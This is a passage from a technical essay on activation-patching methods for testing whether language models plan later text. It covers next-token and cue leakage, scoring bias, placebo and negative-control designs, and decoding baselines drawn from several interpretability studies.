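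$$\frac{20}{60}-\frac{20}{100}\approx 0.33-0.20=0.13$$

The apparent gain of 13 percentage points comes entirely from discarding cooking prompts. If the transplant had disrupted the machinery prompts instead, the same procedure would have produced a false loss. Forcing "The" keeps all 100 prompts in both conditions and gives the correct gain of zero.

Statisticians call this problem conditioning on a variable that the treatment has affected. Comparing runs within each prompt and giving each prompt equal weight in both conditions avoids the shift in the mix of prompts, but it loses every prompt that never produces the chosen token after the transplant. If the model always picks its most probable token, either all of a prompt's runs are kept or all are dropped, so reweighting can't correct the shift. Choosing donors by their next token before the transplant avoids the problem because it leaves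 the set of recipient prompts unchanged.

### Cue leakage

Forcing tokens is little help if the transplant has in effect changed the prompt. Ma and Rui's rhyme-word patches come close to doing this. Their donor and recipient prompts differ only in the last word of the first line, for example "fear" in the donor and "fright" in the recipient. The donor's activations at "fear" depend only on that word and the text before it, which is the same in both prompts. If a researcher copies those activations at every layer, including the initial embedding of the word, each later position receives exactly what it would have received in the donor run. The patch is then equivalent to replacing "fright" with "fear" in the recipient prompt.

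When all layers were patched at the rhyme word, the donor's rhyme appeared in 76 percent of completions in Qwen3-32B, 85 percent in Gemma-3-27B and 75 percent in Llama-3.1-70B. These figures largely measure how reliably each model rhymes with the word it is given. Patching a single low layer can have much the same effect, as the layer-1 patch from "fear" onto "fright" showed.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) describes the general problem that, where two prompts contain different words, patching those positions early in the network comes close to replacing the words themselves. Wang's prompts gave a familiar word a new meaning, such as "small means big", and asked for a synonym of it. The old meaning lowered the score of the right answer, "big", relative to a distractor, "tiny". Wang copied in activations from a neutral prompt that had a bland word in place of "small".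 The prompts differed at the defined word and at its later mention in the question, while "big" appeared in both. Of all the two-position patches, the one at the differing positions always worked best. It could recover much of the advantage "big" had lost when applied near the input, where it amounts to little more than swapping the words.

Both prompts contain the word "big", so copying its activation from one to the other transfers only what the word has picked up from a different context. To test whether that content mattered, Wang kept the patches at the other two positions and replaced the activation at "big" with one from an unrelated item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases. But most of the unrelated items had a different target word, so the replacement usually changed both the word and its context. Wang acknowledges that only a donor with the same target word could separate the two.

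Patching a token that is identical in both prompts therefore removes the crudest form of cue leakage, but the token can still have gathered a cue through attention. This may have happened in the one positive result at the line break. Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Three of them attend almost exclusively from the line break to the rhyme word. When Ma and Rui replaced only the outputs of these five heads with those produced when the donor's rhyme word is in place, the donor's rhyme appeared in 57 percent of completions, compared with 63 percent for the best patch of the whole vector. So most of the information that matters at the line break comes directly from the rhyme word. It may be the start of a plan for a particular ending, or a copy of the sound that the ending has to match. The shared opening words do not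 distinguish between these explanations, since both the plan and the sound would reach the end of the line through attention.

### Leakage through scoring

Another kind of leak, scoring leakage, can arise after the model has finished writing. A paragraph usually has no single target word to count, so researchers often use an embedding model to turn the output and the donor's original text into vectors, then measure how similar the vectors are. If the embedding model gives extra weight to the opening of a text, a transplant that reproduces only the donor's first few words raises the whole paragraph's score, even if the rest of the output is unrelated to the donor's text.

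Embedding models are biased toward the start of a text. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted meaningless filler into documents and compared the vectors before and after. Filler at the start lowered the similarity by up to 12.3 percent more than filler at the end. Deleting half the sentences from the start gave a median similarity 10.6 percent lower than deleting them from the end. Writers often put their main point first, which could explain these results without any bias in the models, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiments with the sentences in random order and got similar results. They suspect the bias arises because training cuts off the ends of long texts.

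*An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared the vector of a full text with the vectors of its parts. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large on one dataset, the similarity was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end.

Pochinkov and colleagues say this bias may confound their scores. Its size there is uncertain because the models that Lee and colleagues name do not include the ones used to score the transplanted paragraphs, and because a paragraph of at most 128 tokens is much shorter than many of the documents on which they measured the bias. A researcher can avoid this uncertainty by deleting the opening tokens from both texts before scoring them, which also keeps a shared forced prefix from raising every score.

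Taking the best of many samples adds to the problem. In the kidney and truck experiment, Pochinkov and colleagues generated 64 outputs per condition and used the one that best matched each topic, so as to measure what information was available and not how reliably the model used it. But if the transplant gives "Monster" only a 5 percent chance of being the first token, the probability that at least one of the 64 outputs begins with it is

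$$1-0.95^{64}\approx 0.96$$

A slight preference for one opening word can then look like a nearly certain effect on the paragraph. Averaging over all 64 outputs would keep the measured effect proportional to how often that word appears.

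## Negative controls and placebo tests for transplants

A forced prefix blocks one path by which a transplant can leak. Another approach leaves the paths open and measures the leakage with a comparison in which leakage could produce the target but a plan could not. Epidemiologists call this a negative control, while political scientists and economists usually call it a placebo test. Researchers in these fields have studied when such comparisons are informative, and most of their findings apply to activation patching.

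### Negative controls in epidemiology

Laboratory scientists often repeat an experiment without its key ingredient. If the effect still appears, something else must be causing it. In 2010 Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen adapted this idea to epidemiology, where researchers often cannot assign treatments themselves. As Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negative controls and how to use them*, a negative control in this sense has to meet two conditions:

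1. It has no causal link to the other half of the comparison. A negative-control exposure replaces the treatment with something that cannot affect the outcome. A negative-control outcome replaces the outcome with something that the treatment cannot affect.
2. It shares the bias structure of the variable it replaces, so that whatever distorts the main comparison also distorts the control.

*Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines* (2026) uses deaths among elderly people as a negative-control outcome, after excluding the 519 people who had been hospitalized with COVID-19. Vaccinated people still died at less than half the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.45, adjusted for age, sex and existing illness). A COVID-19 vaccine cannot plausibly prevent more than half of deaths from other causes, so most of this difference must reflect who gets vaccinated. The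 ratio was 0.36 in the first 90 days and 0.56 afterwards, as expected if people close to death seldom get vaccinated. An estimate of the vaccine's benefit against COVID-19 from the same data probably has the same bias.

### Three kinds of placebo test

*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (2025) notes that authors use the term "placebo test" in different ways. In *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (2023), Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe collected 110 such tests from political science journals and sorted them by whether the researcher changes the treatment, the outcome or the population.

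Their main example is a study by Peisakhin and Rozenas of Russian television in Ukraine. Precincts with better reception of Russian news channels voted more for pro-Russian parties in 2014, but those places might have favoured Russia anyway. Peisakhin and Rozenas therefore ran all three kinds of test. They replaced news reception with reception of Russian sports channels, which they assumed would not affect votes, and found no association with voting. They replaced the election result with earlier characteristics of the precinct, such as its share of Russian speakers, which the broadcasts could not have changed. They also repeated the analysis among satellite television owners, who did not depend on the signal, and again found no association.

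Eggers and colleagues write the estimate from any study as

$$\hat\delta=\delta+b+\varepsilon$$

where $\delta$ is the true effect, $b$ the bias and $\varepsilon$ the sampling error. The placebo analysis has the same three parts, $\hat\delta_p=\delta_p+b_p+\varepsilon_p$. For the test to be informative about bias, the true effect $\delta_p$ should be zero, and $b_p$ should be zero if the main study is unbiased and different from zero if it is biased. This link between the two biases is the key assumption, and the data alone cannot confirm it. Satellite owners may be richer and more mobile than other Ukrainians, for instance, so the bias among them could be weaker or of another kind. Eggers and colleagues accordingly advise changing as little as possible, just enough to remove the true effect.

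A placebo test "fails" if it finds an effect. Let $p_0$ be the probability of a failure when the main design is sound and $p_1$ the probability when it is biased. By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the odds that the design is sound as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{biased}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{biased})}\times\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}$$

After a failure, the last factor is $p_0/p_1$ instead. Suppose $p_0$ is 0.05. If the test would catch a bias 80 percent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 4.75 and a failure divides them by 16. If it would catch a bias only 10 percent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 1.06, which barely changes them. Researchers often present a pass as validation without asking how likely the test was to fail.

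Even a sensitive negative control can mislead. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's caveats, points out that a control can show an effect because of a problem that the main comparison doesn't have. A control can also show no effect because two biases cancel out. Bots and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance which biases the control should detect, how closely it must share them with the main comparison, and what will count as a null result.

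### What the tests become in a patching experiment

In patching, the researcher decides which runs receive the transplant, so there is no counterpart to the precincts that favoured Russia anyway. The total effect of the transplant is easy to estimate. The difficulty lies in what it carries. If $\delta$ stands for the effect of a plan, then $b$ is the effect of everything else that arrived with it, such as the donor's next token. The three kinds of placebo test then translate like this:

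| What changes | Russian television in Ukraine | Transplant experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Reception of sports channels | A donor that carries the leak but not the plan |
| Outcome | Share of Russian speakers | Later text that leakage would produce but a plan would not |
| Population | Owners of satellite television | Prompts on which there is nothing to plan |

Mentions of Godzilla can serve as a placebo outcome for the earlier donor, which is about to begin a paragraph on monster trucks with "Monster". If the transplant carries only that word, some outputs should be about film monsters or energy drinks, because "Monster" can begin text about those too. A plan for a paragraph about trucks would not make the model write about Godzilla, so if Godzilla is mentioned more often with the transplant than without it, the word is leaking. This doesn't show that the leak explains the outputs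 about trucks, since an activation could carry both the word and a plan. Mentions of engines would not work as a placebo outcome, because a plan for trucks would increase them as well.

Another placebo outcome checks the scoring by comparing the patched outputs with two paragraphs sampled from the same prompt, the one the donor run wrote and a second one. The model computes the activation at the last prompt token before it samples any text, so the activation is the same for both paragraphs and cannot make the outputs more like the first than the second. If the outputs still resemble the first paragraph more, the experiment has passed on its text in some other way, for example through a forced opening copied from it.

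Reciting the days of the week can serve as a placebo population, because each day follows from the one before. If the donor is about to write "Wednesday, Thursday, Friday" and the recipient "Sunday, Monday, Tuesday", a transplant that only makes the recipient start with "Wednesday" will also put "Friday" in third place. A researcher can run the whole experiment on such lists, including any forced prefix, and check whether the analysis still reports a planned "Friday". The assumption of linked bias is weak here because days of the week follow from the first day far more rigidly than words in ordinary prose follow from the first word, so a failed placebo test would exaggerate the leak in the main experiment.

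*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) uses a placebo population much closer to the main one. The researchers asked models questions with an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, when the car has to be there to be washed. They recorded the activation at the last token of a version that stated the requirement, then copied it into the original question and into a counterpart where the requirement no longer applied. In Qwen3-14B, the transplant shifted the original questions towards the right answer by 6.38 nats (a unit of log-probability), multiplying the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by about 590. The counterparts shifted by −0.84 nats, within the 1-nat limit the researchers had set beforehand. An activation that simply pushed the model to answer "drive" should have had a large effect on both. The result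 is therefore evidence against the transplant merely copying an answer, although the experiment tests an immediate choice rather than later text.

### Donors that test for disruption

Most controls in patching experiments are placebo treatments, which replace the donor and leave the rest of the experiment unchanged. The simplest is a **self-patch**, which overwrites the recipient's activation with its own recorded value. The output should not change, so any change exposes an error in the code, such as a patch at the wrong layer or position. Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) ran self-patches alongside unpatched reruns in *RouteVerify* to check for such errors, but self-patches cannot show what a real donor contains.

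A **zero vector** removes the recipient's information at the patched position without adding any from a donor. It tests whether the model produces the target simply because its own information is missing. In an empty-context transplant, for example, it gives one estimate of how often the target would appear without a donor. But the network normally produces nothing like a zero vector at that position, so the model may output nonsense, which would make almost any real activation look informative by comparison.

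The **mean activation**, averaged over many prompts at the same layer and a similar position, is a more natural way to delete information. It keeps what such activations share, such as signs that the text is in English and that a new paragraph is starting, and removes most of what is specific to one prompt. An average over only paragraphs about vehicles would still contain information about vehicles, so the prompts need to cover a broad range of topics. If they do, a target that appears with the real donor but not with the mean must depend on something specific to that donor, which could be its next token rather than a plan.

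A **random direction of equal norm** tests whether any change of the same size would have done. With $h_r$ for the recipient's activation, $h_d$ for the donor's and $u$ for a random vector of length 1, Du and colleagues replaced the activation by

$$\tilde h = h_r+\lVert h_d-h_r\rVert\,u$$

The patched activation is then as far from the original as it would be after a real transplant, but in an arbitrary direction.

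Wessel (2026) used a similar control in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*. The task was to complete patterns of arbitrary words that follow either the rule ABA, as in "cat dog cat", or ABB, as in "cat dog dog". Without any examples in the prompt, Gemma 2-2B completed 1 percent of ABA patterns correctly. Adding a vector computed from runs with ten examples raised this to 86 percent, while adding random vectors of the same length gave 0.5 percent. Wessel correctly concludes that a generic disturbance cannot explain the improvement.

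A random vector is a very weak control, so beating it doesn't justify a stronger conclusion. Gemma 2-2B's activations have 2,304 entries, so a random vector's component along any fixed direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{2304}=1/48$, or 2 percent, of the vector's length. If some direction in the activation makes the model write "Monster", a random vector will contain almost none of it. A transplant that carries only next-token information will therefore beat random vectors easily.

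### Donors from other prompts

Unlike zeros or noise, an activation from an **unrelated sentence** is one the network produced while reading text, so it has a normal size and structure. But it differs from the real donor in its next token, its prompt words and its target, so a difference in results could come from any of these.

An unrelated donor isn't a neutral baseline either. In Wang's experiments on redefined words, activations from a neutral version of the same item restored 92 to 106 percent of the right answer's lost advantage over the distractor. When all three patched activations came from a different item, average recovery over 50 random pairings per model ranged from −58 to −416 percent. These activations lowered the right answer's score by 7.6 to 16.3 nats, whereas same-item activations lowered it by at most 1.8 in four of the five models. The other item's right answer may have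 competed with the recipient's own. The difference between results with a real donor and an unrelated one can therefore include both benefit from the first and harm from the second, so researchers should report the unpatched rate alongside both.

Wang's random pairings are an example of a **shuffled donor** control, which keeps the same donor activations but assigns them to the wrong recipients. This preserves what the donors have in common and shows how often a target turns up by chance, which matters if many donors share targets such as "night" and "light". Repeating the shuffle gives a distribution to compare the real result with. Even the best of Wang's 50 pairings had negative recovery in every model.

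Repeated placebo analyses can also reveal that a method finds effects too easily. Eggers and colleagues describe how Fowler and Hall rechecked a claim that shark attacks in New Jersey had cost Woodrow Wilson votes in 1916. They ran the same analysis on 593 combinations of state and election year without shark attacks and found a significant effect in 27 percent of them, when about 5 percent would be expected by chance. Repeatedly shuffling the donors in a transplant experiment can provide the same check. It won't reveal next-token leakage, because shuffling gives each recipient the wrong next token along with the wrong target.

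*RouteVerify* shows how a transplant can pass such controls without carrying what it seems to carry. Du and colleagues studied nine mixture-of-experts models, in which a router scores many subnetworks, called experts, to choose the few that process each token. The models had to judge whether a step in a worked solution was correct. The researchers copied the router's scores between a correct solution and one with an error, then measured the change in the model's preference for the answer "INCORRECT" over "CORRECT".

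Copying the scores at every layer moved the judgment towards the donor's label in all nine models, and did so more than random changes of the same size. This could reflect either a transfer of information about correctness or a loss of confidence. Suppose the preference for "INCORRECT" is −2 on the correct solution and +2 on the faulty one, and the patch pulls both to 0. Each preference has moved 2 units towards the other solution's label, although the patch carried no information about correctness.

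One control used matched donors from other problems, with the same label as the original donor and, where possible, the same type of error at a similar place. In eight of the nine models, these donors shifted the judgment more than the original donors. Depending on the model, the original donors reversed 6 to 23 percent of the verdicts, the donors from other problems 7 to 35 percent, and noise 3 to 11 percent. The effect was therefore not specific to the solution that the scores came from.

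In the decisive comparison, Du and colleagues patched the same recipient solution twice, once with scores from a correct step of another problem and once with scores from an incorrect step. A loss of confidence would affect both runs equally and cancel out. Only one of the nine models, GPT-OSS-20B, showed a clear difference between the two donors. In six models, the difference was below 15 percent of the total shift, with 95 percent confidence. The comparison could detect a difference, since it did so in eight of the nine models when Du and colleagues copied the residual stream at a single layer.

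Du and colleagues then tested that positive result. Correct and erroneous steps may differ in wording, so a transplant could carry the wording rather than the correctness. As a placebo, they compared two donors with the same label, one of which looked more erroneous to a simple classifier that saw only the words. Six of the eight models they could test met all the criteria set in advance. In OLMoE, however, this difference in wording alone produced about two-thirds of the original effect. The same reasoning applies to planning, with the next token in place of the wording.

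Some controls keep the same donor but patch a different location. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed a vision-language model a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. Patching 16 attention heads moved the model to a different panel in 85.9 percent of cases, against at most 0.1 percent for 16 random heads from the same layers. Wessel's attention-head patches raised zero-shot accuracy on ABA patterns from 1 to 56 percent, while random heads left it below 1 percent. These comparisons show that the chosen heads matter, but heads that merely pass on the donor's next token would also do much better than random ones.

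### Separating the next token from the target

A control for next-token leakage has to change either the target or the next token and keep the other fixed. The table shows whether each donor should increase the target's frequency under three simple explanations of what the real transplant carries.

| Control donor | Only the next token | Only a cue from the prompt | Only a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
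| Self-patch | No | No | No |
| Zero vector | No | No | No |
| Mean activation | No | No | No |
| Random direction of equal norm | No | No | No |
| Unrelated sentence | No | No | No |
| Shuffled donor | No | No | No |
| Same next token, different target | Yes | No, if its prompt lacks the cue | No |
| Same target, different next token | No | Yes, if its prompt has the cue | Yes |

Six of the eight rows are the same under every explanation. Their results can show that the real transplant has a specific effect, but they cannot be used to tell whether that effect comes from a plan or a leaked token. Adding more unrelated sentences or random vectors makes the estimate more precise but still does not distinguish between the two.

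A **next-token-matched donor** has the same immediate next token as the real donor but a different target. If the real donor is about to write "Monster trucks", the matched donor might come from a prompt that leads to a paragraph beginning "Monster movies". Both transplants push the recipient to start with "Monster". If both lead to trucks equally often, the shared word is enough to explain the effect. But if trucks appear in 60 percent of outputs with the real donor, 25 percent with the matched donor and 5 percent with an unrelated one, the shared word accounts for roughly 20 percentage points and does not explain the other 35.

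Eggers and colleagues point out that a placebo test requires only that the two biases occur together, whereas subtracting one result from the other requires them to be equal. For the subtraction to work here, the leak must be equally strong in both transplants. It won't be if the real donor gives "Monster" a probability of 90 percent and the matched donor gives it 30 percent, so a researcher should match the probability as well as the word, or force "Monster" in every run. Matching the first three or four tokens gives a stricter test when the target comes much later.

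The matched donor also needs the right baseline. Any foreign activation can disrupt the recipient, which may lower the target's rate while the leaked word raises it. If a recipient mentions trucks in 10 percent of unpatched runs, disruption might remove 8 percentage points and leakage add 8, so the matched donor would appear to have no effect. *Negative controls* warns about this cancellation. An unrelated donor disrupts the recipient without supplying the word, so comparing the matched donor with it is more likely to reveal the leak than comparing the matched donor with the unpatched run.

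A **donor with the same target but a different next token** tests whether the effect depends on the original next token. For example, the donor might be a run about to open its paragraph on monster trucks with "On" instead of "Monster". If trucks still appear more often than with an unrelated donor that also begins with "On", the word "Monster" was not necessary for the effect. The new opening must not suggest the target by itself, so "Massive" would be a poor choice. Unlike the matched donor, this one should produce a positive result if there is a plan. A null result is harder to interpret, because the plan may be stored at a different layer or position in the new donor.

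Neither donor controls for cue leakage unless the researcher also matches the prompts. The run that leads to "Monster movies" probably had a prompt about films, and both runs that lead to trucks had prompts about trucks. To separate the cue from the plan, the researcher should use a matched donor whose prompt mentions trucks but whose run leads to another topic. For example, the prompt could ask for a paragraph on films first and one on trucks later.

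Gandikota and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by making each explanation predict a different answer, so that a single patched output could identify what the activation carried. Their donor and recipient runs had different images and asked about different shapes. If the patch copied the donor's answer, the recipient would give the donor's letter. If it carried the location of the answer, the recipient would give the letter in that panel of its own image. If it carried only the question, the recipient would find the donor's shape in its own image and give the letter there. If it copied the layout of the donor's image, the recipient would give yet another letter.

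They patched the whole residual-stream vector at the last position before the answer, one layer at a time. Up to layer 20 of 36, the patch changed almost nothing. From layer 23 to layer 29, the recipient mostly output the letter its own input had at the donor's location, and from layer 30 it output the donor's letter in at least 95 percent of cases. So a patch at the same position carried a location in the middle layers and the next token near the output. Counting only whether the answer changed would not have distinguished these two effects.

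We can adapt the design to later words. Suppose the donor prompt asks for a sentence that ends with the capital of Texas, and the recipient prompt asks for one that ends with the largest city of another state. A transplanted plan should produce "Austin", while a transplanted cue should produce "Houston" because the recipient would apply its own question to Texas. If both sentences open with the same few words, the next token does not help predict which city comes at the end.

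None of these 2026 studies uses a next-token-matched donor with a later word as the target. Wessel comes closest, in the step that identified the relevant attention heads, which used pairs of prompts with different rules but the same correct answer. For instance, an ABA prompt that ends in "cat dog" and an ABB prompt that ends in "dog cat" should both continue with "cat". If a patch from the first prompt copies the answer, the model still outputs "cat" on the second. If the patch carries the rule, the model should move towards "dog". On such pairs, the effect of the leading head for ABB patterns grew from 0.9 with one example in the prompt to 7.4 with ten.

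Wessel's accuracy results should be read with more caution. In the experiment that reached 56 percent, donor and recipient ended in the same two words, so the donor's next token was also the recipient's correct answer. Wessel argues that this was not simple copying, because patching only the heads that retrieve the answer reached just 18 percent. But copying could also produce that lower figure, since an incomplete patch could transfer a copied answer incompletely.

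Wessel's "shuffled-token donors" provide better evidence. Despite the name, they are chosen to follow the same rule as the recipient while sharing none of its words. The donor's next token is then always wrong for the recipient, as it would be for a donor with the same target and a different next token. With one example in the prompt, Llama 3.1-8B completed 60 percent of ABA patterns correctly. Patching the heads that carry the rule raised this to 83 percent, whether or not the donor shared the recipient's words. In Gemma 2-2B and Qwen 3-4B, donors with different words produced only 69 and 52 percent of the improvement that donors with the same words did. A copied next token therefore cannot explain the result in Llama, while in the other two models part of the effect depended on the particular words.

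## Baselines for decoding future text from an activation

Many claims that language models represent later text rest on decoding. A researcher takes an activation, runs it through a probe or transplants it into a new prompt, and measures how much of the later text can be recovered. The score means little without a baseline that shows how well the researcher could have done with no activation, with only its next token, or with only the words of the prompt. Early work used tables of word pairs as a baseline, and recent work uses embeddings of everything the model has written so far. The choice of baseline often affects how much of the score is left to be explained by planning.

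### *Future Lens* and the bigram table

In *Future Lens*, Pal and colleagues tested how well single activations from GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model, predict tokens beyond the next one. They compared four decoders. The first was a linear map from the activation to scores for a later token. The second was a linear map from the activation to the last-layer activation at the later position, which the model's own unembedding matrix then converted into scores. The other two transplanted the activation into a short prompt, which was either a generic phrase or a sequence of ten vectors trained separately for each layer.

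As a baseline, Pal and colleagues used a bigram table compiled from 900,000 documents, which predicts each token from the one immediately before it. For the token after the next one, the table was right 20.1 percent of the time, while the trained prompt reached more than 48 percent at layer 14. At that layer, the linear maps were right about 25 percent of the time and the generic phrases about 20 percent, if we average the results reported for short and long tokens.

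A bigram table is a simple baseline for next-token leakage because it shows how often one word is enough to predict the next, as "New" predicts "York". Such leakage was likely at the test positions because Pal and colleagues kept only those where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. At layer 14, transplanting the activation into a generic phrase did no better than the bigram table, and the linear maps did only slightly better.

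The trained prompt did much better, but the comparison with the bigram table isn't quite fair. When scoring later tokens, Pal and colleagues inserted the donor run's own tokens into the recipient, so the patched model already had "New" in its context when it predicted "York". This is a forced prefix, but it uses the donor's next token, whereas a control for leakage would use a neutral one. A better baseline would be a prompt trained in the same way and followed by "New", with no transplant. GPT-J may well predict more from that than a bigram table can, and if so, 20.1 percent is too low a baseline.

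One result counts against pure next-token leakage. With the trained prompt, accuracy for the next token was highest at the last layer, but accuracy for later tokens was highest at the middle layers. If the transplant had supplied only the next token, accuracy for later tokens should also have peaked near the last layer. The middle layers must therefore supply some other information, although it need not be a plan. For example, the vector at "in" in "Madison Square Garden is located in" can carry the name of the arena, which makes "York" almost certain once the model also sees "New".

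Accuracy also rose with the predictability of the text, from 26 percent where GPT-J's confidence in its next token was below 30 percent to 95 percent where it was above 90 percent. A bigram table probably does better on predictable text too, so the table's average accuracy doesn't show how much the activation contributes there. Pal and colleagues had no bigram baseline for tokens further ahead, and they list the shortage of baselines among their limitations. Hanna and Ameisen point out that Pal and colleagues don't call their finding planning.

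### Control tasks for trained decoders

Training a decoder creates another problem, because a decoder with enough adjustable weights can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. ELMo can't have learned tags that the researchers made up, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

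$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's success on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, since it could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on the random tags to 80.6 percent but barely affected its score on the real ones.

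*Understanding AI from the Inside* follows the usual reading, treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. If that were true, the probe should succeed whatever vectors it received. The paper's method, which uses prompts as probes, scored 74 percent on random tags. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. Hewitt and Liang themselves found that selectivity differed between two layers of ELMo with the same probe, so the vectors matter too. The same problem complicates any control task for the trained prompt in *Future Lens*, which also uses a language model to read the activation.

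Random labels are most useful when they preserve the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning would work when patched. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognizing the position alone. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognizing the position. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this shuffled control. The average margin was 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

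The main shortcut for a planning probe is to predict later words from the next token. To control for this, a researcher could group the activations by the token the model is about to write, shuffle the later words within each group, and retrain the probe. A probe that relies only on the next token would do equally well on real and shuffled labels, so any advantage on the real ones must come from something else in the activation. This is the decoding counterpart of a next-token-matched donor. Ma and Rui's comparison of their rhyme probes with probes on general text also guards against ordinary predictability. But neither shuffling within next tokens nor high selectivity rules out cue leakage, because an activation can encode the prompt's topic, which predicts later words whether or not the model has planned them.

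### Revealed tokens as a measure of paragraphs

A bigram table is of little use as a baseline for a whole paragraph. *ParaScopes*, by Pochinkov and colleagues, follows up the 2024 paragraph-break study by Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues. It adds baselines that express the amount of information as a number of tokens. It compares the output of the empty-context transplant with what the same model writes from the same blank prompt followed by the first 1, 5 or 10 tokens of the real paragraph.

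They also trained a linear map from the outputs of Llama's last 12 layers to a vector of 1,024 numbers. SONAR, a network that compresses text into such vectors and reconstructs text from them, then decoded the vector into a paragraph. For a realistic upper limit, they had the model regenerate the paragraph from its full original context. They scored each output by how similar its embedding was to the original paragraph's.

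| Output | What produced it | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | The blank prompt alone | 0.20 |
| Transplant | The blank prompt with the donor's activations | 0.43 |
| Five revealed tokens | The blank prompt and the first five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Trained map | A SONAR vector predicted from the activations | 0.55 |
| Regenerated | The whole original context | 0.82 |

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the activations hold information comparable to about five tokens of the coming paragraph. They take this as evidence for their Decodability Hypothesis.

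The scores depend partly on the measure. With a different embedding model, the transplant scored 0.33 and five revealed tokens scored 0.44, a wider gap than in the main comparison. Pochinkov and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini compare the outputs with the originals. It rated the subject as at least in a related field for 76 percent of outputs from the trained map, 51 percent with ten revealed tokens, 43 percent from the transplant and 4 percent of blind outputs. The order changed for shared details with some supporting facts. Five revealed tokens reached that level in 17 percent of outputs, the transplant in 15 percent and the trained map in only 3 percent.

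### What "worth five tokens" means

The average similarity conceals how much individual transplants vary. On a scale from the blind output to the regenerated one, the transplant covers this fraction of the distance:

$$\frac{0.43-0.20}{0.82-0.20}\approx 0.37$$

An average recovery of 37 percent could mean that every transplant recovers about that share of what there is to recover, or that 37 percent of transplants work as well as the full context and the rest do nothing. Pochinkov and colleagues report that transplants often either miss the task completely or continue quite accurately, which is closer to the second possibility. The "five tokens" equivalence therefore applies to the average and need not describe what any one activation contains.

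The revealed-token baseline addresses next-token leakage. If a transplant contributed only the donor's next token, it should score about as well as one revealed token. A score close to that of five revealed tokens suggests that the activations usually carry more than the next token, as long as the similarity score doesn't depend too heavily on the opening words. The bias of embedding models towards the start of a text and the final-layer jump in the kidney and truck experiment are both reasons for caution.

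Pochinkov and colleagues print five randomly selected sample outputs, which show why the opening words matter. In one, the original paragraph begins "Understanding your migraine triggers", while the transplant produced "Understanding the importance of sleep". In another, the original begins "In conclusion, the concept of meritocracy", and the transplant produced a paragraph that begins "In conclusion, the concept of" but is about nothingness. Five examples can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a transplant can reproduce several opening words without a plan for the paragraph's subject.

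Cue leakage is a bigger problem because the revealed-token baseline leaves out the prompt. A language model wrote this dataset's prompts from web pages, using a template with a title and a list of topics. Llama could attend to the whole prompt at the paragraph break. An activation that had only copied "migraine triggers" from the prompt would let the recipient write a paragraph on migraines, which would resemble the original far more than a blind output would.

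Such a copied topic could easily help as much as revealing the first five tokens. In the meritocracy example, those tokens are probably "In", "conclusion", a comma, "the" and "concept", none of which identifies the subject. The word "meritocracy" would be much more useful for reproducing the paragraph. The revealed-token baseline therefore measures how many opening tokens would help as much as the activation does, but not whether that help comes from a plan or from the topic of the prompt.

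A better baseline for the second explanation would give the model words from the prompt, such as "migraine triggers", followed by a blank line, with no transplant, and score the output in the same way. The transplant's success would be evidence of a plan only if it beat this baseline. If it did, the next step would be to look for content that the prompt doesn't supply, such as the order of the arguments in the paragraph. In the example about a poetry conference, the model with the transplant wrote about a conference but left the year, date, location and field as blanks in square brackets.

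The trained map needs a similar baseline. Pochinkov and colleagues fitted it on 100,000 paragraphs, and it recovered subjects well but supporting details poorly, as expected from a decoder that mainly detects the topic. Training the same kind of map from an embedding of the prompt to the SONAR vector would show how well the topic alone predicts the paragraph. A topic explanation is even more plausible for their attempt to decode an outline of the whole text from the end of the prompt. Of these outlines, 54 percent matched the subject at least moderately, but only 24 percent shared even minimal details. For example, an outline about the extinct human species *Homo floresiensis* was decoded as one about small dinosaurs.

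Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when information about the next paragraph appears. In Gemma-2-9B, they transplanted activations from tokens up to ten positions on either side of the paragraph break, using 20 pairs of topics. The outputs' average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 when the activations came from tokens before the break, 0.48 when they came from the break and 0.65 when they came from tokens after it. They interpret the rise as the model forming its plan just in time. Leakage would produce the same pattern, because before the break the next token belongs to the first paragraph, and after it the model has already written some of the second.

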